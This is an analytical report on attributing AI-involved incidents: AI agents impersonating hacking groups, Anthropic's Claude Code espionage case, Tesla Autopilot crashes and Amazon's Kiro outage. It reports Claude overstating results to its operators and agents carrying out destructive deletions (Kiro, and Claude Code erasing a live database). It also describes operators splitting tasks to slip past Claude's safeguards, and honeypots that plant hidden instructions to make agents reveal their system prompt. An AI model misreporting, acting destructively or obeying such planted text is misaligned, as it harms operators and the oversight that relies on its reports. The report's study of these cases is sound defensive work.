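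All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise, with the attackers controlling two to 12 computers. None of the ten runs on the military network counted as a compromise, although in one the attacker took over two machines after the defender had stopped working. The military network's internal barriers affected the outcome far more than which group the agent was imitating.

The researchers then counted how many of the techniques each agent used on the company network appear in the public profile of its assigned group:

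| Assigned group | Country | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

They concluded from these figures that people could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. They warned that false flags would become "trivially accessible" to anyone who can use a suitable model, and that this would affect the sanctions and indictments that rely on attribution.

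### Whether attribution by method has collapsed

The percentages measure how much of an agent's behaviour was compatible with a profile, not how well it distinguished one group from another. All five profiles in the paper's appendix include more than a dozen of the same techniques, such as logging in with valid accounts and searching through files, so an agent that uses them scores a match whichever group it is imitating. To show successful impersonation, the researchers would have needed to score each agent against the other four profiles as well. If the agent playing APT28 had matched the profile of APT29 almost as closely, its 71% score would be weak evidence that it resembled APT28 in particular. The researchers also didn't test an agent without a profile, so nobody knows how high an ordinary AI attacker would have scored.

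The agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques that their profiles listed and the test networks allowed. The researchers themselves write that the resulting footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone might mistake them for those of the real groups.

The paper's better-supported finding is that the agents resembled one another. All 20 runs began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' software for managing their computers, a tactic none of the profiles describes. The paper argues that the groups became more distinct later in an attack, and names one characteristic technique each for APT28, APT29 and APT41. But its results list each of those techniques under at least one other group's profile.

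If every group used similar agents, analysts would more often have to admit that they did not know who was responsible, whereas successful impersonation would lead them to accuse the wrong party. The experiment gives some evidence that agents could make groups harder to tell apart, but much less that they could impersonate a particular group. An analyst might even learn to recognise the habits of a particular AI system, though this would identify only the attacker's tool and not its user.

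The paper reports no blind test of whether the imitation would fool an analyst. The language model that carried out the attacks also turned the logs into lists of techniques, which a human supervisor checked. A useful blind test would mix records of real intrusions by the five groups with records from AI agents, including some agents without a profile. Analysts would not be told who produced each record, and would name the attacker and state their confidence. If they confidently blamed Lazarus for an agent's work, that would be good evidence for the paper's conclusion, whereas answers of "unknown" would support only the finding that AI attackers look alike.

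The researchers had some interest in a dramatic result. Several work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops the agent framework and the smaller defender model, and the company that supplied the test networks also had an author on the paper. The researchers openly report the experiment's weaknesses, including its reliance on a single attacking model. A preliminary test with someone else's framework reproduced the results for two of the five groups.

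Imitating a hacking group does now take less work. Each profile was a few pages of text drawn from public sources, and anyone with a capable agent can write another in an afternoon. Widespread copying would make a group's habits weaker evidence of its involvement, even if each copy is imperfect. Automated systems that match an intrusion to a list of techniques are probably easier to mislead than an experienced analyst. But analysts had lost confidence in such evidence long before these agents existed, because popular hacking tools had already made many groups look similar. Talos was warning against attribution from software alone in 2018.

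### Evidence that imitation leaves intact

The agents did not write custom malware, try to hide their tracks, or use encrypted channels to control the computers they had taken over. Real groups do these things in ways that analysts can compare. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of evidence central to the Olympic case, where investigators examined a custom program in detail. A stronger model, or one with better instructions, might well fill these gaps.

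An imitator working from public descriptions can copy only what has been published, and would not have a group's private source code or control of the servers it uses. Investigators could make imitation harder by keeping some traces secret, as the police withhold details that only a culprit would know. But Rid and Buchanan argue persuasively that publishing evidence makes an accusation more credible, lets others correct it, and helps potential victims defend themselves.

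A forged trace also has to be consistent with the other evidence. Kaspersky found the mismatch in the Olympic malware because a program contains many signs of how it was built, and the attackers had changed only one. An AI agent could check for such contradictions before releasing its malware, but it would have to anticipate every comparison investigators might make.

Attackers still need to rent servers, which creates records outside the victim's network. Kaspersky traced the Olympic attackers' control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria, which provided the customer's email address and details of a connection from Norway. That connection came from a commercial privacy service, and another lead ended at a small network in Kazakhstan. Police or an intelligence agency might have learned more by demanding payment records or watching the accounts.

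Hackers' personal mistakes can be more revealing. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike connected a hacker's online nickname to a man named Chen Ping, then found photographs in Chen's online albums that led to a Chinese military building in Shanghai. Another attacker would not have produced this evidence just by imitating the group's methods. Someone could still plant a false identity online, so investigators would need to check how old the accounts are and whether independent records support them.

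Some attacks also require things that a language model cannot supply. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Iran's enrichment plant and, very likely, centrifuges to test the worm on. Few governments had both. This kind of evidence is less useful for attributing ordinary break-ins, because AI can provide much of the skill those attacks require.

Attackers who want a particular result can disguise their methods more easily than their motive. Disrupting the Olympics made more sense for Russia than for North Korea, regardless of whose code the malware resembled. But several parties may want the same result, and an attacker trying to frame another party will choose a target that party would plausibly attack.

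Intercepted orders and human sources can reveal who planned an attack even when the malware is well disguised. They are also the evidence outsiders are least able to examine, as the British figure of 95% illustrates. An attacker who relies on a commercial AI model may also leave a record in the logs of the company that runs it, and imitating another group's habits does not change that record.

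## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs by itself, in a spying campaign. It accused China of being behind the campaign, relying on its own records of how people had used Claude.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

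- Hackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases.
- AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.
- The hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002.

### Whether the campaign took place

According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators had written a program that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then used freely available hacking tools to scan networks, exploit weaknesses, try stolen passwords and sort the data it copied.

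Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's research on dangerous AI capabilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity, and over the next ten days staff banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

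Anthropic's account is reasonable evidence that the campaign took place. Anthropic had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards, and the organisations it says it warned could have contradicted an invented story. But the details come only from Anthropic, which named none of the victims. Three of its employees later added, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), that the attackers had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

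Accounts from outside Anthropic added little independent support. Hassan and Ernst (2025), two US senators, asked the national cyber director when Anthropic had told the government about the campaign and which agencies were investigating, but they took their facts from Anthropic's report. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakenly described at least 30 breaches, when Anthropic had reported about 30 targets.

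Security specialists objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) notes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same attackers had hit them. The Stack pointed out that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on another group that used AI and had suspected links to China.

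Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing lets those recipients check part of Anthropic's account, but it doesn't help a possible victim without an agreement. If Anthropic had published the indicators, many more people could have tested whether the intrusions happened, though they would have learned little from them about how much of the work AI had done.

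### How Anthropic arrived at 80–90%

Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It published no formula and was inconsistent about what it had measured. The report applies the figure to "tactical work", the shorter announcement to the campaign as a whole, and Graham's written testimony to the campaign's tasks.

The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude did 86% to 99% of the work in each. Counting tasks or decisions could give quite different results.

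"Tactical work" apparently excludes building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took the most human labour. If, for example, engineers had spent 400 hours building it, and the attacks had then taken 180 hours of Claude's time and 20 hours of human review, AI would have done 90% of the work during the attacks but only 30% of all the work.

The request rate is better evidence of automation. At the peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its announcement and corrected the error a day later.) But the speed doesn't show that Claude was deciding what to do next, because an ordinary script can work just as fast. The records might show that, for example if Claude changed its plan after finding an unexpected database, but Anthropic did not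 publish them.

People made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each intrusion campaign involved perhaps four to six such decisions. In weapons terminology, a human was in the loop at those points, although the operators may have approved whatever Claude recommended. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

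Some researchers doubted that Claude could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get such obedient and reliable work from models that frustrated everyone else. This objection is now much weaker. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cite tests from April 2026 in which two newer models completed a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. These results make Anthropic's figure more believable, but they can't confirm what an older model did in September 2025.

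Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, and how reliable its output had been. Answering her questions would require Anthropic's detailed records. The campaign's low success rate isn't enough to answer them, because nobody knows how many of the same 30 targets a human team would have breached.

### The case against China

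Anthropic stated its "high confidence" in Chinese state sponsorship without giving its reasons in the report. Klein told CyberScoop some of them. The clues vary in how many innocent parties might share them and how easily an impostor could stage them:

| Clue | Who else might share it | How easily someone could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure that overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored activity | Other customers, if the servers came from a commercial host | Easily with rented servers; with difficulty if only the earlier group controlled them |
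| Behaviour that overlapped with that activity | Anyone with similar tools and habits | Fairly easily, from published descriptions |
| Targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security | Other intelligence services and industrial spies | With some effort, because the impostor would have to attack those targets |
| Work mostly from 9 am to 6 pm, with weekends off | Office workers in the same time zone, which Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share with China | Very easily, by keeping to a timetable |
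| No activity during a Chinese holiday | Anyone who happened to stop work then | Very easily, with a calendar |

The infrastructure could be the strongest clue, but Klein did not say what kind it was. The holiday is hard to assess because CyberScoop did not name it. China had no nationwide public holiday in September 2025, so the pause must have fallen in another month or on a minor holiday.

Working hours and holidays can help distinguish a Chinese group from a careless European one, but they are almost useless for detecting a false flag. AI has also made a known group's methods easier to imitate. Even if the hackers were Chinese, they may not have worked for the state, since private companies keep office hours too. Of the clues Klein disclosed, only the choice of targets and the overlaps with earlier state-sponsored groups point to a government.

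Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence, and Graham's written testimony also cited technical evidence for the attribution. Withholding evidence can be justified, because a group that learns which habit exposed it can change that habit. But readers then have to trust Anthropic's judgement on the attribution, the claim with the greatest diplomatic consequences.

China denied the accusation. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quotes a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the attribution "unfounded speculation". China would probably have denied the accusation whether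 or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence of innocence. But the published report gave no evidence for naming China, so Lin's objection to it was fair.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own system, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was convenient. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later espionage by Chinese-speaking operators and a Russian group, who also used Claude despite the risk of detection.

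Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argued that frightening stories help to sell AI. Anthropic also had a political interest in naming China, since Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers. LeCun had an interest too, since his employer competed with Anthropic and released open models. These motives are a good reason to want an outside check of the attribution, but they don't show that it is wrong.

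David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, defended such disclosures after Anthropic's September 2026 report. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) quotes his warning that companies will stop sharing these cases without incentives or a legal duty to do so. That is a sound reason not to punish companies for admitting misuse, but companies could publish more evidence when they accuse a government.

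The wording of the accusation has varied. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious and doesn't assert state control. MITRE cites one source for every technique, apparently Anthropic's report, so its entry doesn't independently confirm the attribution. In September 2026 Anthropic referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This sounds weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic did not present it as a retraction, and it used "suspected" for other groups in the same report.

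### What the provider sees and what victims see

Suppose Claude tries a stolen password on a company's database at 14:03:07. The AI provider may have a record of the operator's instruction, Claude's command to its hacking tool (a "tool call") and the tool's reply. The victim has a record of a login from an unfamiliar address at that second, but probably no evidence that an AI made it. Each party alone would know only part of what happened, but an investigator with both records could match them by time and account name.

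Investigators can also use each set of records to check the other. Anthropic found that Claude had often exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Relying on Claude's summaries alone would therefore overcount successes, but a victim's login records would show whether a password had worked.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. It believed they had passed their access to other teams after the first intrusions, but those teams' later work would not appear in its records unless they also used Claude. Attackers can also divide the work between models, as in an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which hackers combined Claude with OpenAI models, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The researchers propose an international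 exchange where AI companies, cloud platforms and others would share signs of such attacks.

A provider's account records can lead to a false accusation. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The billing records would have implicated the keys' innocent owners. In another case, the company learned details about the culprits that a victim could hardly have learned from network traces. It identified two members of a Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and knew that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company.

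The Russian case in that report has some of the outside support that the GTG-1002 case lacked when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic described spies who took control of hotel Wi-Fi systems and redirected guests to malicious software. Microsoft had already reported the same method in July 2026 and linked the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The two attributions may not be fully independent, because Anthropic knew of Microsoft's findings. This time Anthropic also published indicators of compromise.

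### Decoys for AI attackers

Outsiders can use honeypots to gather some evidence without help from a provider or a victim. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, database or password, that a defender isolates and monitors. It has no legitimate users, so any contact is suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent honeypots, which are designed to attract AI attackers and distinguish them from people and ordinary bots.

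One method is to hide an instruction in the text that the decoy sends back, such as a request to run an unusual command before continuing. A simple bot can't interpret the request, and a human hacker would probably ignore it, but a language model may obey. The defender can also measure response times, since a model can read and answer an unfamiliar question faster than a person can type. The decoy might also get an agent to reveal its model's name or its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. Investigators would then know which provider to ask for records.

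Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added hidden instructions to Cowrie, a widely used decoy that imitates a server with remote login, to detect AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade's Reworr and Volkov reported about 8.1 million hacking attempts in roughly three months, of which only eight, or about one in a million, came from potential AI agents. The trial took place before the Claude Code campaign, so it is weak evidence of how common such attackers are now. The count may also have missed agents that ignored the instructions or included people who followed them out of curiosity.

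A decoy on the open internet would probably not have detected GTG-1002, because its operators chose their targets. A decoy inside a victim's network would have been more likely to work, since Claude searched those networks for databases and other valuable systems. It could have given the victim evidence, independent of Anthropic, that the attacker was an AI, but not proof of who had sent it. Even a captured system prompt in Chinese would not settle that, because an operator who expected someone to read it could have written it as a false flag.

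## Machine or user in two Tesla crashes and an Amazon outage

Only Anthropic had full records of what Claude had done in the 2025 spying campaign. After an accident, the system's maker also often holds the best records, and it may have to pay damages if they show that its product failed. In April 2021, police said nobody had been driving a Tesla that crashed in Spring, Texas, and suspicion fell on Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system. Tesla blamed the driver for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Amazon blamed "user error" for a December 2025 outage, after which employees told a newspaper that an AI agent called Kiro had deleted part of a cloud service.

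Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, so a human is on the loop. Kiro can plan and make software changes by itself, within the permissions people give it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency of blame to fall on the nearest human, even when that person had limited control over the automated system. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little training. Elish doesn't claim that operators are always innocent, so testing the idea on a case means asking how much control the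 person had.

### The empty driver's seat in Spring

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S set off from its owner's home, left the road at a bend after about 550 feet, hit a tree and caught fire. The owner and his passenger died. According to The Dallas Express, Harris County constable Mark Herman said his preliminary investigation was not complete but was finding that there was "no one at the wheel". The owner's body was in the back seat, and many people concluded that the car had been driving itself.

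But the position of a body after a crash doesn't prove where the person was sitting before it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) read the car's event data recorder and examined the steering wheel. In October 2021, it announced that people had been sitting in both front seats and that the car had reached 67 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit (NTSB, 2021).

According to Insurance Journal's *Driver in Suspicious Texas Tesla Crash Apparently Moved to Rear Seat* (2023), the recorder showed a fastened driver's seat belt and accelerator movements "consistent with driver activity" in the last five seconds. Anyone can buckle a belt across an empty seat, but someone had also pressed the accelerator almost to the floor, and a body had bent the steering wheel. A home security camera had filmed both men getting into the front seats. At an average of 40 mph, the car would have covered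 the 550 feet in about nine seconds, leaving the owner hardly any time to climb into the back before the crash. The NTSB concluded that he had moved there afterwards.

The NTSB also determined that Autopilot could not have worked on the street because it had no lane lines (Fortune, 2023). Shepardson and Jin of Reuters reported that the data showed no use of Autopilot since the man had bought the car. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as speeding and loss of control due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The driver's blood alcohol was 0.151 grams per decilitre, almost twice the legal limit.

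This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because people first blamed the machine and overlooked the human who had been in control. The later finding did not make the driver a scapegoat for Tesla, since much of the evidence against him, including the bent wheel, the security video and the blood test, did not depend on the company. But the correction was slow. The NTSB took six months to say that someone had been in the driver's seat and almost 22 months to publish its final report.

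Drivers can also blame the machine. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 killed a grandmother in her home in Katy, Texas, and the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed. Without the car's data, investigators would have had to rely mostly on the driver's account, and he had an obvious reason to blame the software.

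### What a car records

An event data recorder, usually part of the airbag controller, saves a few seconds of basic measurements from before and during a crash. Those measurements were enough in Spring, where the main dispute was whether anyone had been driving. If driver assistance was on, investigators also need data from the driving computer, which processes the camera and radar signals.

After a serious crash, a Tesla's driving computer packs video, sensor readings and messages between the car's components into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the file into an "augmented video", which marks what the software detected and what it commanded the car to do.

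| Question | Event data recorder | Driving computer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and was anyone pressing the pedals? | Yes, for the last few seconds | Yes, often for longer |
| Was driver assistance on? | Often not recorded | Yes |
| What had the car detected? | No | Yes |
| What warnings did it give? | Usually not recorded | Yes |
| Was the driver watching the road? | No | Only indirectly, for example from hands on the wheel, unless a camera films the driver |

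### The crash file Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo later sued Tesla.

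The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) reports that when the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. Tesla said it had searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

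In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that Tesla had received it after the crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), the car had uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes, received an acknowledgement and deleted its own copy. The experts could recover that copy because deleting a file usually removes only the record of where its data are stored, and the data remain until something overwrites them.

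Alan Moore, an engineer working for the plaintiffs, also found the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the data change. Anyone who later obtains the server's copy can use the hash to check whether it matches the file the car sent. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes The Washington Post's account that a hacker known as greentheonly helped by finding the key data within minutes, working on a copy of the computer's memory in a Starbucks near Miami airport.

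Electrek accused Tesla of a deliberate cover-up, and some of the trial testimony looks bad for the company. A police investigator said a Tesla lawyer had told him in 2019 that he didn't need a subpoena, and had then dictated his letter requesting data. The police received call logs and an owner's manual, but no snapshot. When the investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, a technician told him the data were corrupted.

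In April 2025, however, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that there was not enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the file or tried to destroy it. Bloom called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the related legal and expert costs, but refused to punish it by deciding the case against it. Bloom had considered the depositions and both sides' arguments, including the allegation that Tesla had misled the police, so the ruling deserves more weight than Electrek's headline. It doesn't clear Tesla completely, because the burden of proof for bad faith was, in the order's words, "exceptionally high".

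For more than five years, only Tesla had a usable copy of the file, and for much of the lawsuit it said there was none. The experts could disprove this only because the police had kept the hardware and nobody had overwritten the memory. Otherwise, the plaintiffs would have lacked the best evidence, even if Tesla had made an honest mistake.

### What the data showed about Autopilot and the driver

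Two months later the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out the facts both sides agreed on. McGee had turned on Autopilot, whose cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake.

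About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. McGee was looking at the floor when another message appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, as Autopilot switched itself off. At 62 mph, the car travels about 150 feet in that time, less than it needs to stop even if the driver brakes at once.

These facts don't show that anything malfunctioned. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking, and Moore never said conclusively that the brakes should have come on. If engineers designed the car not to brake while the driver was accelerating, it may have worked as intended. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the design was unsafe.

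They had other evidence of a poor design. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on country roads like this one. Moore testified that the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering, according to Electrek. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, but Tesla did not reply.

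Both sides could use McGee's driving history. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which drivers get for repeatedly failing to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla could argue that it had warned him many times, and the plaintiffs that it had recorded his misuse and let him carry on.

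The hardest question was whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people use phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers had crashed at the same junction without Autopilot. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which suggests that trusting Autopilot made him more careless. But he also said he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, believed that overconfidence in the car had led to the crash, but admitted it would be speculation to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot. Sensor data could not show what he would have done in a car without it.

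### A verdict that divided the blame

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported that on 1 August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million. The jury assigned McGee the other 67%. It valued the harm at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The percentages reflect the jurors' judgement of responsibility and could not have been measured from the car's data.

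Tesla (2025) argued in its request to overturn the verdict that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. This argument resembles a moral crumple zone because it would have put all the blame on the driver. But McGee had much more control than Elish's pilots. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and he told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. It was reasonable to assign him most of the blame, but not all of it, because Tesla had decided to let him use the system there.

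The order in which evidence becomes available can create a crumple zone. McGee confessed on an emergency call within minutes of the crash, but the plaintiffs needed more than five years to get the car's record of what it had detected. A jury with only the confession might have found it much easier to blame him alone. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* speculated before the trial that marketing cars as autonomous might instead make jurors more willing to blame designers than users.

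Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states asked the court in July to cancel the judgment or order a new trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that also supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

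A partial win for Tesla might not change the division of blame. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and that a company that met industry standards and tried to reduce misuse does not meet that test. If the judges instead limited punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million, and Tesla would still be 33% to blame.

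### "User error" at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary, the report relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the software ran in. A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

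In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It has since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

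The rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* explains how the two accounts fit together. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended because of a human error. If both accounts are right, the outage needed the agent's decision as well as the permission error:

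| | Kiro tries to delete the environment | Kiro makes a smaller repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions too broad** | Outage | Probably no outage |
| **Permissions set correctly** | Approvers can stop the deletion | Probably no outage |

Lawyers call each of these a "but-for" cause, because the harm would not have happened without it. Finding one doesn't rule out the other, so Amazon can be right about the permissions and still be wrong to deny that AI was a cause.

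Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that a person could have caused the same outage, but not that a person would have been equally likely to. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers with the same excessive permissions would delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent once in 100. The permission error would be the same, but using the agent would make an outage 100 times as likely. Amazon has not published the actual rates. If it did, customers could judge how much of the risk came from Kiro, which AWS also sells to them.

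The phrase "user error" also does not identify the user. Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and ran the access controls, so the person at fault could be whoever started Kiro, whoever set up the role, or managers who allowed engineers to use an agent this way. Amazon's explanation fits the moral crumple zone better than Tesla's does, because Amazon blamed human error and defended its product. Still, Amazon did not publicly name an employee, and by requiring peer review it acknowledged that its procedures needed fixing.

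Users sometimes accept this kind of blame. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code erased a website that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating, along with years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had led the system to treat the live site as safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data with help from AWS, said he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. As with Kiro, a human mistake made the agent's destructive action possible.

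### The deleted mention of AI

Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. The denial left open whether AI had been involved.

In March 2026, another dispute followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site and app. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. The document did not concern the December outage, so the deletion is not evidence that Amazon concealed Kiro's part in it.

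The deletion could have been an attempt to protect the company's AI business or an ordinary correction of a mistaken first draft. The document's edit history, showing who removed the words, when and why, would help distinguish the two.

Amazon replied publicly that only one of the outages had involved AI tools, that its cause was "unrelated to AI", and that none of the outages had involved AI-written code. But it also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer would not have made the change without that advice, the tool was one of the causes. The outdated page was another, much like the old intelligence records behind the strike on the school in Minab.

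Amazon could settle most of the argument over the December outage by publishing Kiro's instructions and commands, along with the permission settings at the time. The commands would show whether the agent chose to delete the environment or an engineer told it to, and the settings would show whether anyone else could have stopped it.

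## Real footage called a deepfake after the Venezuelan boat strike

In September 2025, President Donald Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that AI had generated the video. The strike was real, as Venezuela's government soon accepted.

A video generator has little autonomy, since it produces what a person asks for. The dispute was not about whether the weapon had chosen its own target.

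### One question to a chatbot

Trump wrote that the 2 September strike had killed 11 "terrorists" from the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua who were taking drugs to the United States. Press coverage collected by Airwars describes a low-resolution clip of a boat zigzagging across the sea before it explodes.

Gizmodo reported that Ñáñez's evidence was an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. He posted its conclusion that the video was "highly likely" to be AI-generated, along with a list of reasons. According to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, one reason was that the explosion looked like a "simplified, almost cartoonish animation".

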